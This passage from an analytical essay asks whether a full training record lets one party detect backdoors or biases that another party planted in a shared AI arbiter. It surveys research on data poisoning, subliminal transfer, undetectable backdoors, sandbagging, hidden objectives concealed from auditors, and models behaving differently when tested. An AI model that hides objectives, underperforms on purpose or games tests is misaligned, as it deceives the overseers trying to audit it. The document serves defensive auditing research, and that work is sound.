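Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that some do survive in models with up to 4 billion weights, more often in the larger ones. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports nearly the opposite trend for a planted preference. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept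 less than 15%.

A wants something closer to a preference than to a command, so the second result should reassure B a little about pre-training. It is less reassuring about post-training, because little or no later training would wear the bias away. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of subversion, since ordinary evaluations reveal it fairly easily. That is probably true of an obvious bias, such as praising A whenever it is mentioned, but a bias that appears only in close cases about military exercises would be much harder to notice.

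### Files that look innocent

Reviewers may miss a bias even if they read every file. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A second copy of the same model, trained on these lists, began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The lists contained only numbers, so a reviewer would have found no mention of owls in them.

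Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw the effect only when they trained a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. The effect also tended to disappear when the model's standing instructions differed from those used in training. They conclude that it is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), however, reports transfer without an add-on.

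Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, may have found the reason for the disagreement. They trained models on 25,800 lists written by a model told to love cats. A model trained with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a model with all its weights trained. But with far more lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference. A guardian's developers would have plenty of data, so B shouldn't count on the effect being fragile.

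It would not be enough for B to reject any recipe with unexplained lists of numbers in it and insist that an unrelated model write the training data. Cloud and colleagues found that the lists work only if both models start from the same base model. But in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a preference for the United Kingdom, for example, passed between unrelated models through short answers to everyday questions, and none of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped it. According to Feng and colleagues, people and AI judges who read such answers can often find subtle traces of the preference. A filter did remove one answer, which was written to console a friend whose pet had died and contained the words "Oh, love, how dreadful".

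A's models would probably write many of the guardian's example disputes. B's lawyers might find each one fair, but they would also need to know which model wrote it and what instructions that model had. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracing where data comes from, checking datasets as a whole and auditing the finished model. The blocs' manifest could make the tracing possible if it listed the training data and the instructions and weights of every model that wrote any of it.

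Testing each file separately can also miss behavior that appears only when files are combined. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

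Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let $a$ be how strongly the model connects German with the task of continuing a list, and $b$ how strongly it connects German with the name. The task and the name always occur together in the first 5,000 lists, so they fix only the sum:

$$a + b = 1$$

Training tends to put most of this on the task. Ordinary conversation is a different task, so the model keeps answering in English there. The ordinary lists have the same task without the German, which pushes $a$ towards 0 and leaves $b$ close to 1, so the model connects German with Michael.

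If this carries over to a guardian, the honest disputes that B and C contribute could strengthen A's bias. A's disputes might all share a feature, such as the format of its defence ministry's reports, and the honest disputes would provide a contrast by lacking it. B could train a test model on A's file alone and find nothing wrong. These experiments used models with about 4 and 8 billion weights, and speaking German is a much cruder trait than leniency towards drones. Still, B should test the whole mixture as well as each bloc's contribution.

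### Random numbers that only look random

A could also follow the recipe with fair data but choose the random numbers dishonestly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some simple models this is enough to plant a backdoor that nobody else can detect in practice.

They consider classifiers, which answer yes or no, written as 1 and −1. Honest training produces a classifier $h$. The dishonest trainer produces another, $\tilde h$, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take any input $x$ and find an almost identical input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

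$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans, and the company then sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get approved. A could likewise change the last digit of a coordinate in its account of a drone exercise to get the result it wants.

The backdoor is undetectable if every practical test $D$ gives almost the same results for both classifiers:

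$$\big|P(D(h)=1) - P(D(\tilde h)=1)\big| \approx 0$$

The theorem's significance depends on what B can see. If B can only query the model, the theorem covers every kind of classifier. It then assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. But this construction adds a hidden check for a digital signature to the model, and a complete training record would reveal that check.

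The more worrying result covers testers who have every weight and the training data itself, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) puts it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of model. One of them adds up many waves:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. The dishonest trainer picks $g_i$ that look random but share a secret pattern. A small, secret change to $x$ then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of the sum. The trainer runs the declared program on the declared data and can even publish the random numbers afterwards. B could notice the pattern only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, even for quantum computers. The other proof covers networks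 with a single hidden layer and assumes that a different problem is hard.

Neither proof covers a large language model, because such a model has many layers and training changes its initially random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. Later researchers extended the theorem to language models using a very strong method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. So nobody has shown whether A could bias a guardian through random numbers alone.

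The blocs can prevent this trick by drawing a seed together and having public software compute every random number from it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest something similar, but warn that it is enough only when the trainer supplies just computing power. They call the case in which the trainer also supplies expertise considerably harder, and leave it for future work. A does supply expertise, since its engineers choose the data and write the graders.

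### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B might be able to clean a model without first checking whether anything is wrong with it, just as people wash their hands without checking them for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and prove that such cleaning works for certain tasks.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. An attacker might know that it gets one particular sum, $x + y$, wrong. The user therefore never asks for that sum. Instead, the user picks a random number $u$ and relies on the fact that

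$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)$$

The program computes the two brackets and adds the results. If the arithmetic uses remainders, all three questions look random, so the attacker can't prepare for them. The program gets all three right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats the procedure with 101 different values of $u$ and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 1%.

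The method requires no trust in the program, but it works only if the task has the right structure. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple functions such as shallow decision trees. A border dispute has no known structure of this kind. To use the method, B would have to replace the dispute with several random ones whose verdicts combine into the correct verdict, and nobody knows how to do that. The researchers call their results preliminary.

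A cruder form of washing might still be worthwhile, in which C employs clerks to restate every submission in a standard form before the guardian reads it. This would probably defeat a backdoor that depends on an odd phrase or, if the clerks round the numbers, on the last digit of a coordinate. The 2022 paper analyses a similar defence, which adds random noise to inputs. That defence works only if the defender knows roughly how big the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. The clerks also can't remove a bias about exercises, because they still have to report that A held one.

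### When nobody cheats

A guardian can end up biased even if A's engineers are honest. One way this happens is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. In 2022, for example, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over the obstacles, but it had not learned to look for the coin.

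Suppose that in all 5,000 example disputes, the communities preparing an attack were also the ones that kept their orders secret. A guardian that punishes secrecy would score as well in training as one that punishes preparation. After training, the guardian that punishes secrecy would rule against a peaceful community that keeps its orders secret and clear an aggressor that publishes them. A complete record would contain the disputes, so B could find the coincidence by counting, but only if someone first thought to count secrecy among the hundreds of features in each dispute.

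Emergent misalignment is stranger because the unintended lesson can have little to do with the training task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when they changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was insecure in both cases, so a reviewer who checked only the code would have missed why the models behaved differently. Betley's team later found that models trained to answer with archaic names for birds could start to talk as if they lived in the 19th century.

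Developers have remedies, but some have side effects. One is to tell the model during training that it should cheat on this particular task, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on cheating examples with such an instruction, which did little harm on its own. When they mixed in ordinary examples, the share of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, but it didn't change under a normal instruction. B would see the problem only if it happened to test the guardian with instructions like those used in training.

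Another remedy is to penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier researchers used such a penalty to keep misalignment from spreading beyond the training task. But in Feng's own experiments, several forms of restraint strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences. The penalty would appear in the recipe as a single number, and B's reviewers could cite evidence for either raising or lowering it.

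xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions, and the company explained that this behaviour had emerged from the model's knowledge of who made it. If that is true, a model can come to favour its maker without anyone planning it. This complicates the claim in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that defenders have an advantage because a secret loyalty, unlike emergent misalignment, has a specific beneficiary. A guardian would probably know that A's engineers had trained it, and the blocs couldn't easily keep this from it, because the project would be in the news. B should therefore check for favouritism towards A even if it is completely sure that A was honest.

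OpenAI had a similar surprise in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company had the data, the code and the logs, and presumably did not intend this behaviour. Its tests before release did not stop the update, and it recognised the problem only once the public was using the model. The case suggests that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will do from a complete training record.

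### Does the record take B further than the developer?

These cases support a more general argument:

1. A perfect record gives B the whole recipe and everything that happened in the run, and nothing else.
2. A developer already has this information about its own models.
3. Developers still can't read off what their models pursue.
4. B can't get more out of the information than a developer can.

If all four premises are true, B cannot tell from even a perfect training record what objectives the guardian pursues. B would know only as much as the developer does.

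The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of having the information, but not of knowing what is in it. The largest models in the experiment by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 1,500 years to finish. A's engineers will have read a tiny part of the guardian's data, and B's reviewers can start out knowing about as much of what it contains as they do.

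The third premise is based on experience. Neither xAI nor OpenAI seems to have known from its records how its model would behave, and behaviour should be easier to predict than objectives. The premise could become false if researchers learned to read objectives from the weights, but nobody can do this reliably for frontier models today. The fourth premise is the weakest, because B may look for things that A never looked for.

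### What the captor knows

If A planted a bias, it knows more than the argument assumes, because it knows which files to look at and what they were meant to do. The record contains the files but not A's intention, so B still knows less than A. The argument's conclusion is therefore too optimistic in the case B fears most.

However, the record makes A's secret easier to find. With a record and a jointly drawn seed, whatever A did to the guardian must be somewhere in the declared recipe, and B has a copy of it. If an engineer from A changed sides and named the batch of disputes, B could check the claim by training a copy of the guardian without that batch. Without a record, A could have used an unlisted file or a doctored checkpoint that no longer exists, and B might have no way to check the engineer's claim if A denied it.

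B can't rely on such an engineer. The staff who run the machines might notice an extra day of training, but fewer people would know about a bias spread across a few hundred documents. A proper record could therefore push A towards methods that need fewer accomplices.

### Studies that the developer never ran

Outsiders can learn more from a record than its owner did, if they try harder. B has a strong reason to search A's data for favouritism towards A and could spend years on it, while A has no reason to look.

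Draganov and colleagues, studying phantom transfer, found no dependable way to filter the hidden preferences out of their data. Seven months later, Jürß and Liò (2026) showed in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that the topic of a preference can often be recovered from the dataset as a whole. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and average the differences. Then they look up the 20 terms closest to that average.

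When they could compare the data with an unbiased version of the model that wrote it, the 20 terms included one related to the hidden preference in 97% of cases and terms related to a preference that wasn't there in 7% of comparisons. When they had to use other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. A complete record could therefore help B a great deal, because B could use the weights of the model that wrote A's disputes to make the more accurate comparison.

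The method by itself wouldn't catch A. In these datasets, a biased model had written every answer, and each dataset had only one bias. The method also finds a topic without showing whether the data is for or against it. B might learn that military exercises come up unusually often in A's disputes, which B would already expect because the disputes are about military exercises.

B could also repeat post-training, leaving out a different batch of disputes each time. If post-training takes 5% of the computation, 20 repeats would take as much computation as one full run. If the guardian stopped favouring A when one batch was missing, B would suspect that batch. But the results of Clarke and colleagues suggest some caution. In their German experiment, removing the ordinary lists would have removed the backdoor, just as removing the poisoned ones would. Similarly, B might blame its own honest disputes.

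So the fourth premise is false as a general rule. B can start its research from the record, and may well learn more about the guardian's objectives than an honest but incurious developer knows. But the methods in all of these studies require the investigator to have something to look for, such as a topic or a favoured party. None of them would give B a list of the guardian's goals, and perhaps nobody would suspect an accidental one, such as punishing secrecy.

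### Would a permanent record deter A?

A might not dare to plant a bias if the evidence will be in B's archive for decades. Methods of analysis will improve, and A's engineers may fall out with their government or write memoirs. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that something exposes the bias. The chance of exposure within 20 years is then

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%$$

This could deter a cautious government, particularly if exposure meant that B and C would stop obeying the guardian. It would deter A much less if A expected to gain a decisive advantage within five years, because the chance of exposure by then would be only about 14%.

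If B discovered in ten years that the guardian excuses A's exercises because of 300 articles in the training data, A could also reply that nobody had noticed the pattern and that honest training often has unintended effects. Research on emergent misalignment would make this quite believable. B could weaken this defense by having A's engineers write down and sign their reasons for including each batch before training begins, so that any false reason would be on record. The drafters of the specification should likewise write down their reasons for each free choice.

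Deterrence does not prevent accidents. Engineers who don't know that their example disputes teach the guardian to punish secrecy will sign the manifest in good faith.

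## What can inspectors learn about objectives from the record and the weights?

Besides reading the record, B's inspectors could question the finished guardian and examine its weights. Researchers have studied such inspections mostly through auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective or habit and another team tries to find it. The auditors usually see only the model, but in a few games they also get the training data.

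### Hunting for planted objectives

Several later games build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earned reward, then trained it further to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

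Four teams are too few for B to estimate a success rate. If a typical team had only a 40% chance of success, at least three of four would still succeed about 18% of the time. The teams also knew there was something hidden in the model, while B wouldn't know whether this was true of the guardian. And a score of three out of four doesn't show how much auditors learn from training data and how much they learn by questioning a model or looking inside it.

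In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, instilled with one of four combinations of training methods. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

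With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best tool and helped only with some models. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been trained not to confess, using the stricter of two methods. For these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A would presumably choose the method that is hardest to detect.

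One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. But the investigator found it in 29 of 32 runs when using a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model reproduced its training data and invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator had no access to that data, but B could read it directly.

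In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners made their game harder by including honest models. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on some tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right. The other team had given the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made honest ones look suspicious. B has to care about both kinds of error, because a false accusation could damage the blocs' agreement almost as much as a missed bias.

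### What the training data adds

The clearest figures on the value of a record come from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). Their AI auditor examined eight models deliberately trained to be harmful and five given harmless training, 20 times each. The harmful models were trained on examples that looked innocent individually. The auditor gave each model a risk score, and Egler and colleagues measured how many harmful models it caught when 1% of the audits of harmless models raised a false alarm.

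To see what this would mean for B, suppose that B starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that A planted a bias. If the auditor catches a share $d$ of bad models and finds nothing in the guardian, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8 \times 0.99}$$

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught | B's suspicion after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after training | 1.4% | 19.9% |
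| The training data | 23.1% | 16.3% |
| Both | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| Both, with tailored tests, summaries of the data and a programming tool | 56.2% | 10.0% |

B learns almost nothing from questioning the models alone. The data helps mainly because the auditor can use it to choose questions. For example, the auditor could spot an unusual phrase in the data, add it to its questions, and see whether the model's behavior changed. If B starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that A cheated, a clean audit using every tool would halve that chance, which is useful but far from assurance. An alarm would be much more informative and would raise it to about 93%.

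The percentages are imprecise because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. At that rate, adding summaries of the data to one of the better combinations cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, though it still caught 59.5% when 5% of harmless audits could raise an alarm. Repeating the audit may help more than adding tools. Ten auditors and a supervisor, using only the data and questions, caught 49.4% without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. They had the most trouble with data that looks innocuous but passes on traits.

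The evidence is similar for loyalty to a particular actor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that auditors found nothing when they could only query the models and didn't know whom the models favoured. Screening the training data did flag planted examples, but only a small number. B would start by checking for loyalty to A, but it doesn't know when that loyalty would become active.

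### Comparing checkpoints

If the finished guardian leans towards A, a record can help B find when the lean appeared. Suppose A saved 1,000 checkpoints. B tests the middle one on border disputes to see which half of the run the lean started in, then repeats the test on that half. After about ten rounds, B has found the two consecutive checkpoints between which the lean appeared, and the record lists the data used between them. This works only if the lean appears fairly suddenly and then stays. It would not work for the early part of pre-training, when the model can't yet judge a dispute.

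Other methods look for changes that the rulings don't reveal. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares how strongly two models favour each possible next token. For a token $v$, the difference is

$$\Delta(v) = \ell_{\text{after}}(v) - \ell_{\text{before}}(v)$$

where $\ell$ is the score that a model gives the token before it turns its scores into probabilities. The simplest version runs both models on many texts and counts which tokens appear most often among the largest changes. The texts need not have anything to do with what the model learned in between. If words such as "routine" and "exercise" rose after one stretch of post-training, even in texts about farming, B would know which disputes to read first.

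B could also compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool, sort these into features that people can try to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers can train sparse autoencoders on the difference between two checkpoints, but have trouble showing that a given feature came from the later training. One approach is to adjust the autoencoder in stages, first to the new data and then to the new model, and keep only the features that appear when both the new data and the new model are present.

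The tool used to compare models can create an apparent difference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example in which researchers knew the true features. A tool with 1,024 slots for 700 features showed a contrast between the features that two models shared and those that only one had. With 4,096 slots for 450 features, the contrast disappeared. B should therefore run any comparison on two checkpoints known to be equivalent, to learn what its tool shows when nothing relevant has changed.

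Comparisons can also find real changes but miss the important one. In a test reported in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Two methods detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption. Published scores won't help B much in choosing a method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that two leading approaches used different kinds of models and measures of success, so their scores aren't comparable.

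### Tracing a behaviour to its data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) combined checkpoints, training data and retraining. They used OLMo 2, whose developer had released the model's checkpoints, training data and software.

The stage they examined trains the model on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. For every pair $d$, they subtracted the average activations for the worse answer from those for the better one, which gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They did the same for a change in behaviour, subtracting the activations for the old answer from those for the new one. The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

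$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}} \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour, and a negative score means it pushes the other way. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30.

They also grouped user prompts and training pairs with similar scores, without specifying what they were looking for. From one group, they learned that the model had started to comply with some harmful requests when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour; it came from pairs that marked the wrong answer as better. So inspectors can sometimes find a problem they hadn't thought of, although a person still had to look at the groups and recognise which one mattered.

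Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model to check the explanation. The original model complied with 7.63% of such requests. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs cut this to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.67%. The answers in the data came from 20 models, and removing everything from the four most implicated cut compliance to 1.17%. This is encouraging for B, because it may be easier to identify a bad contributor than every bad example.

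Most of the older methods use gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that these methods struggle with large models because training on one example changes an enormous number of weights by a tiny amount each, so its effect is hard to distinguish from noise. Retraining is a good check on any method. *DATE-LM* (2025), for example, reports a test that removed the ten examples a method ranked highest for each planted falsehood, retrained the model, and checked whether it repeated the falsehood less often. B should be slow to accuse A based on a ranking that nobody has checked by retraining.

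### Removing A's data

Suppose that A contributed 2,000 of the 5,000 example disputes. B and C can test what those disputes do without trying to spot the bad ones:

1. They train a small model on the whole recipe.
2. They train a second one from the same starting weights, leaving out A's 2,000 disputes.
3. They train some controls, each without 2,000 disputes chosen at random.
4. They give every model 1,000 pairs of close cases. In one case of each pair, a community in A moves armed drones to the border with B. In the other, a community in C does exactly the same.

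For each model, they subtract the share of "no breach" rulings for C from the share for A. Call this the gap. If the model trained on everything excuses A in 62% of cases and C in 50%, its gap is 12 points. If the model without A's data excuses them in 51% and 49%, its gap is 2. The effect of A's data is then

$$(62 - 50) - (51 - 49) = 10 \text{ points}$$

Removing 2,000 disputes may make the model more lenient or stricter towards everyone, but comparing the matched cases would cancel out that effect.

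B shouldn't react to a 10-point difference from a single comparison. If the gap varies between honest training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Training five models of each kind and comparing the averages would reduce this to about 1.9 points, and a 10-point difference would then be unlikely to arise by chance. The controls show whether removing any 2,000 disputes has a similar effect. In the experiment by Xiao and Aranguri, removing 12,000 random pairs slightly increased the harmful behaviour, to 8.18%.

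| Gap with A's data | Gap without it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | A's disputes cause most of the lean |
| 12 | 12 | The lean comes from elsewhere, such as the graders or the pre-training text |
| 1 | 1 | A model of this size has no lean that these cases reveal |
| 2 | 12 | A's disputes correct a lean that something else causes |

The first result would justify excluding A's disputes until A explained them, but it wouldn't prove intent. A may in fact hold more exercises than C, and the model may have learned this from A's disputes. The blocs would have to decide whether a community's record of peaceful exercises should count in its favour. The lean may also depend on the combination of A's disputes and someone else's, so B and C should repeat the test without their own contributions.

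An honest A would hope for the third result, but a dishonest A would also try to produce it if it were careful. The lean might depend on something that the 1,000 pairs don't contain. To catch a bias towards a habit of A's forces, the blocs' lawyers would have to write pairs of equally threatening movements, only one of them a customary exercise. A could also have put the same lesson into the pre-training text, so that removing A's disputes made no difference.

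Finally, the small model may not learn what the guardian learned. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones picked up malicious behaviour from a little poisoned data faster than smaller ones. A small model might also be unable to recognise close cases, and then it couldn't learn to favour A only in those. B can use small models to screen many batches, but for the few that matter most, it should repeat the guardian's post-training at full size.

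### Tests that the guardian recognises

All of this testing assumes that the guardian rules in tests as it would in a real dispute. Taylor and colleagues point to evidence that leading models can already show awareness of being tested and behave differently as a result. The guardian might notice that an invented dispute is tidier than a real one, or that the drones belong to a unit that doesn't exist. A could have trained it to be fair in such cases. A model could also learn to behave differently in tests without any help from A.

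B could make its tests from old disputes, using genuine submissions and changing as little as possible. It could also search the record for examples that reward behaving differently in tests. In the sandbagging game, the most successful method was training on a single correct demonstration, which made the underperforming models show their full ability. B could similarly train a copy of the guardian on a few fair rulings against A and see how much its other rulings changed. But some honest models also improved after such training, and the game used questions with clear right answers, which a close border case may not have.

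Inspectors can also examine the guardian's activations, which it can't easily disguise. In one set of AuditBench models, a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success at finding a hidden hostility to AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But a fair guardian must know a great deal about A, including its geography, its laws and how its army trains, so features that become active whenever A is mentioned may reflect only that knowledge, or loyalty as well.

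They could suppress those features and see whether A starts losing cases. But a fair guardian might also rule against A more often if it lost information about A's long history of peaceful exercises. Suppressing the equivalent features for B and C would give a comparison, though only a rough one if the guardian started with more information about A. Changing activations can also produce misleading results. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models' activations towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

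### Who would the inspectors be?

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine their work more closely. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* compares this access to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

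METR can publish its findings without approval. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

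OpenAI was further behind in October. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes the company as saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

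Inspectors can also have financial ties to the companies they inspect. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

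These arrangements are better than testing a model from outside, but B would need stronger terms. B and C should choose and pay their own inspectors, and A shouldn't be able to redact anything that B's inspectors want to tell their government about the guardian. A would also have to disclose the architecture, because B needs it to repeat the training or run the experiment with A's disputes.

B's inspectors also need tools that A didn't build. Claude models did the auditing in AuditBench and in most of the experiments by Egler and colleagues. As with code review, B would need a model developed independently of A's, but using one might not reduce detection much. When the auditors in Egler's experiments had the training data and could question the models, Claude caught 20.3% of harmful models at a 1% false alarm rate, and OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. B would also need independent software for interpreting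 activations, since a sparse autoencoder from A could lack a feature for favouring A.

Before the real inspection, C could plant a bias towards A in some small models, leave others clean, and ask B's inspectors to tell them apart. The inspectors would learn roughly how often they miss a bias and how often they wrongly flag a clean model. The blocs could then agree in advance how much to trust a clean report on the guardian.
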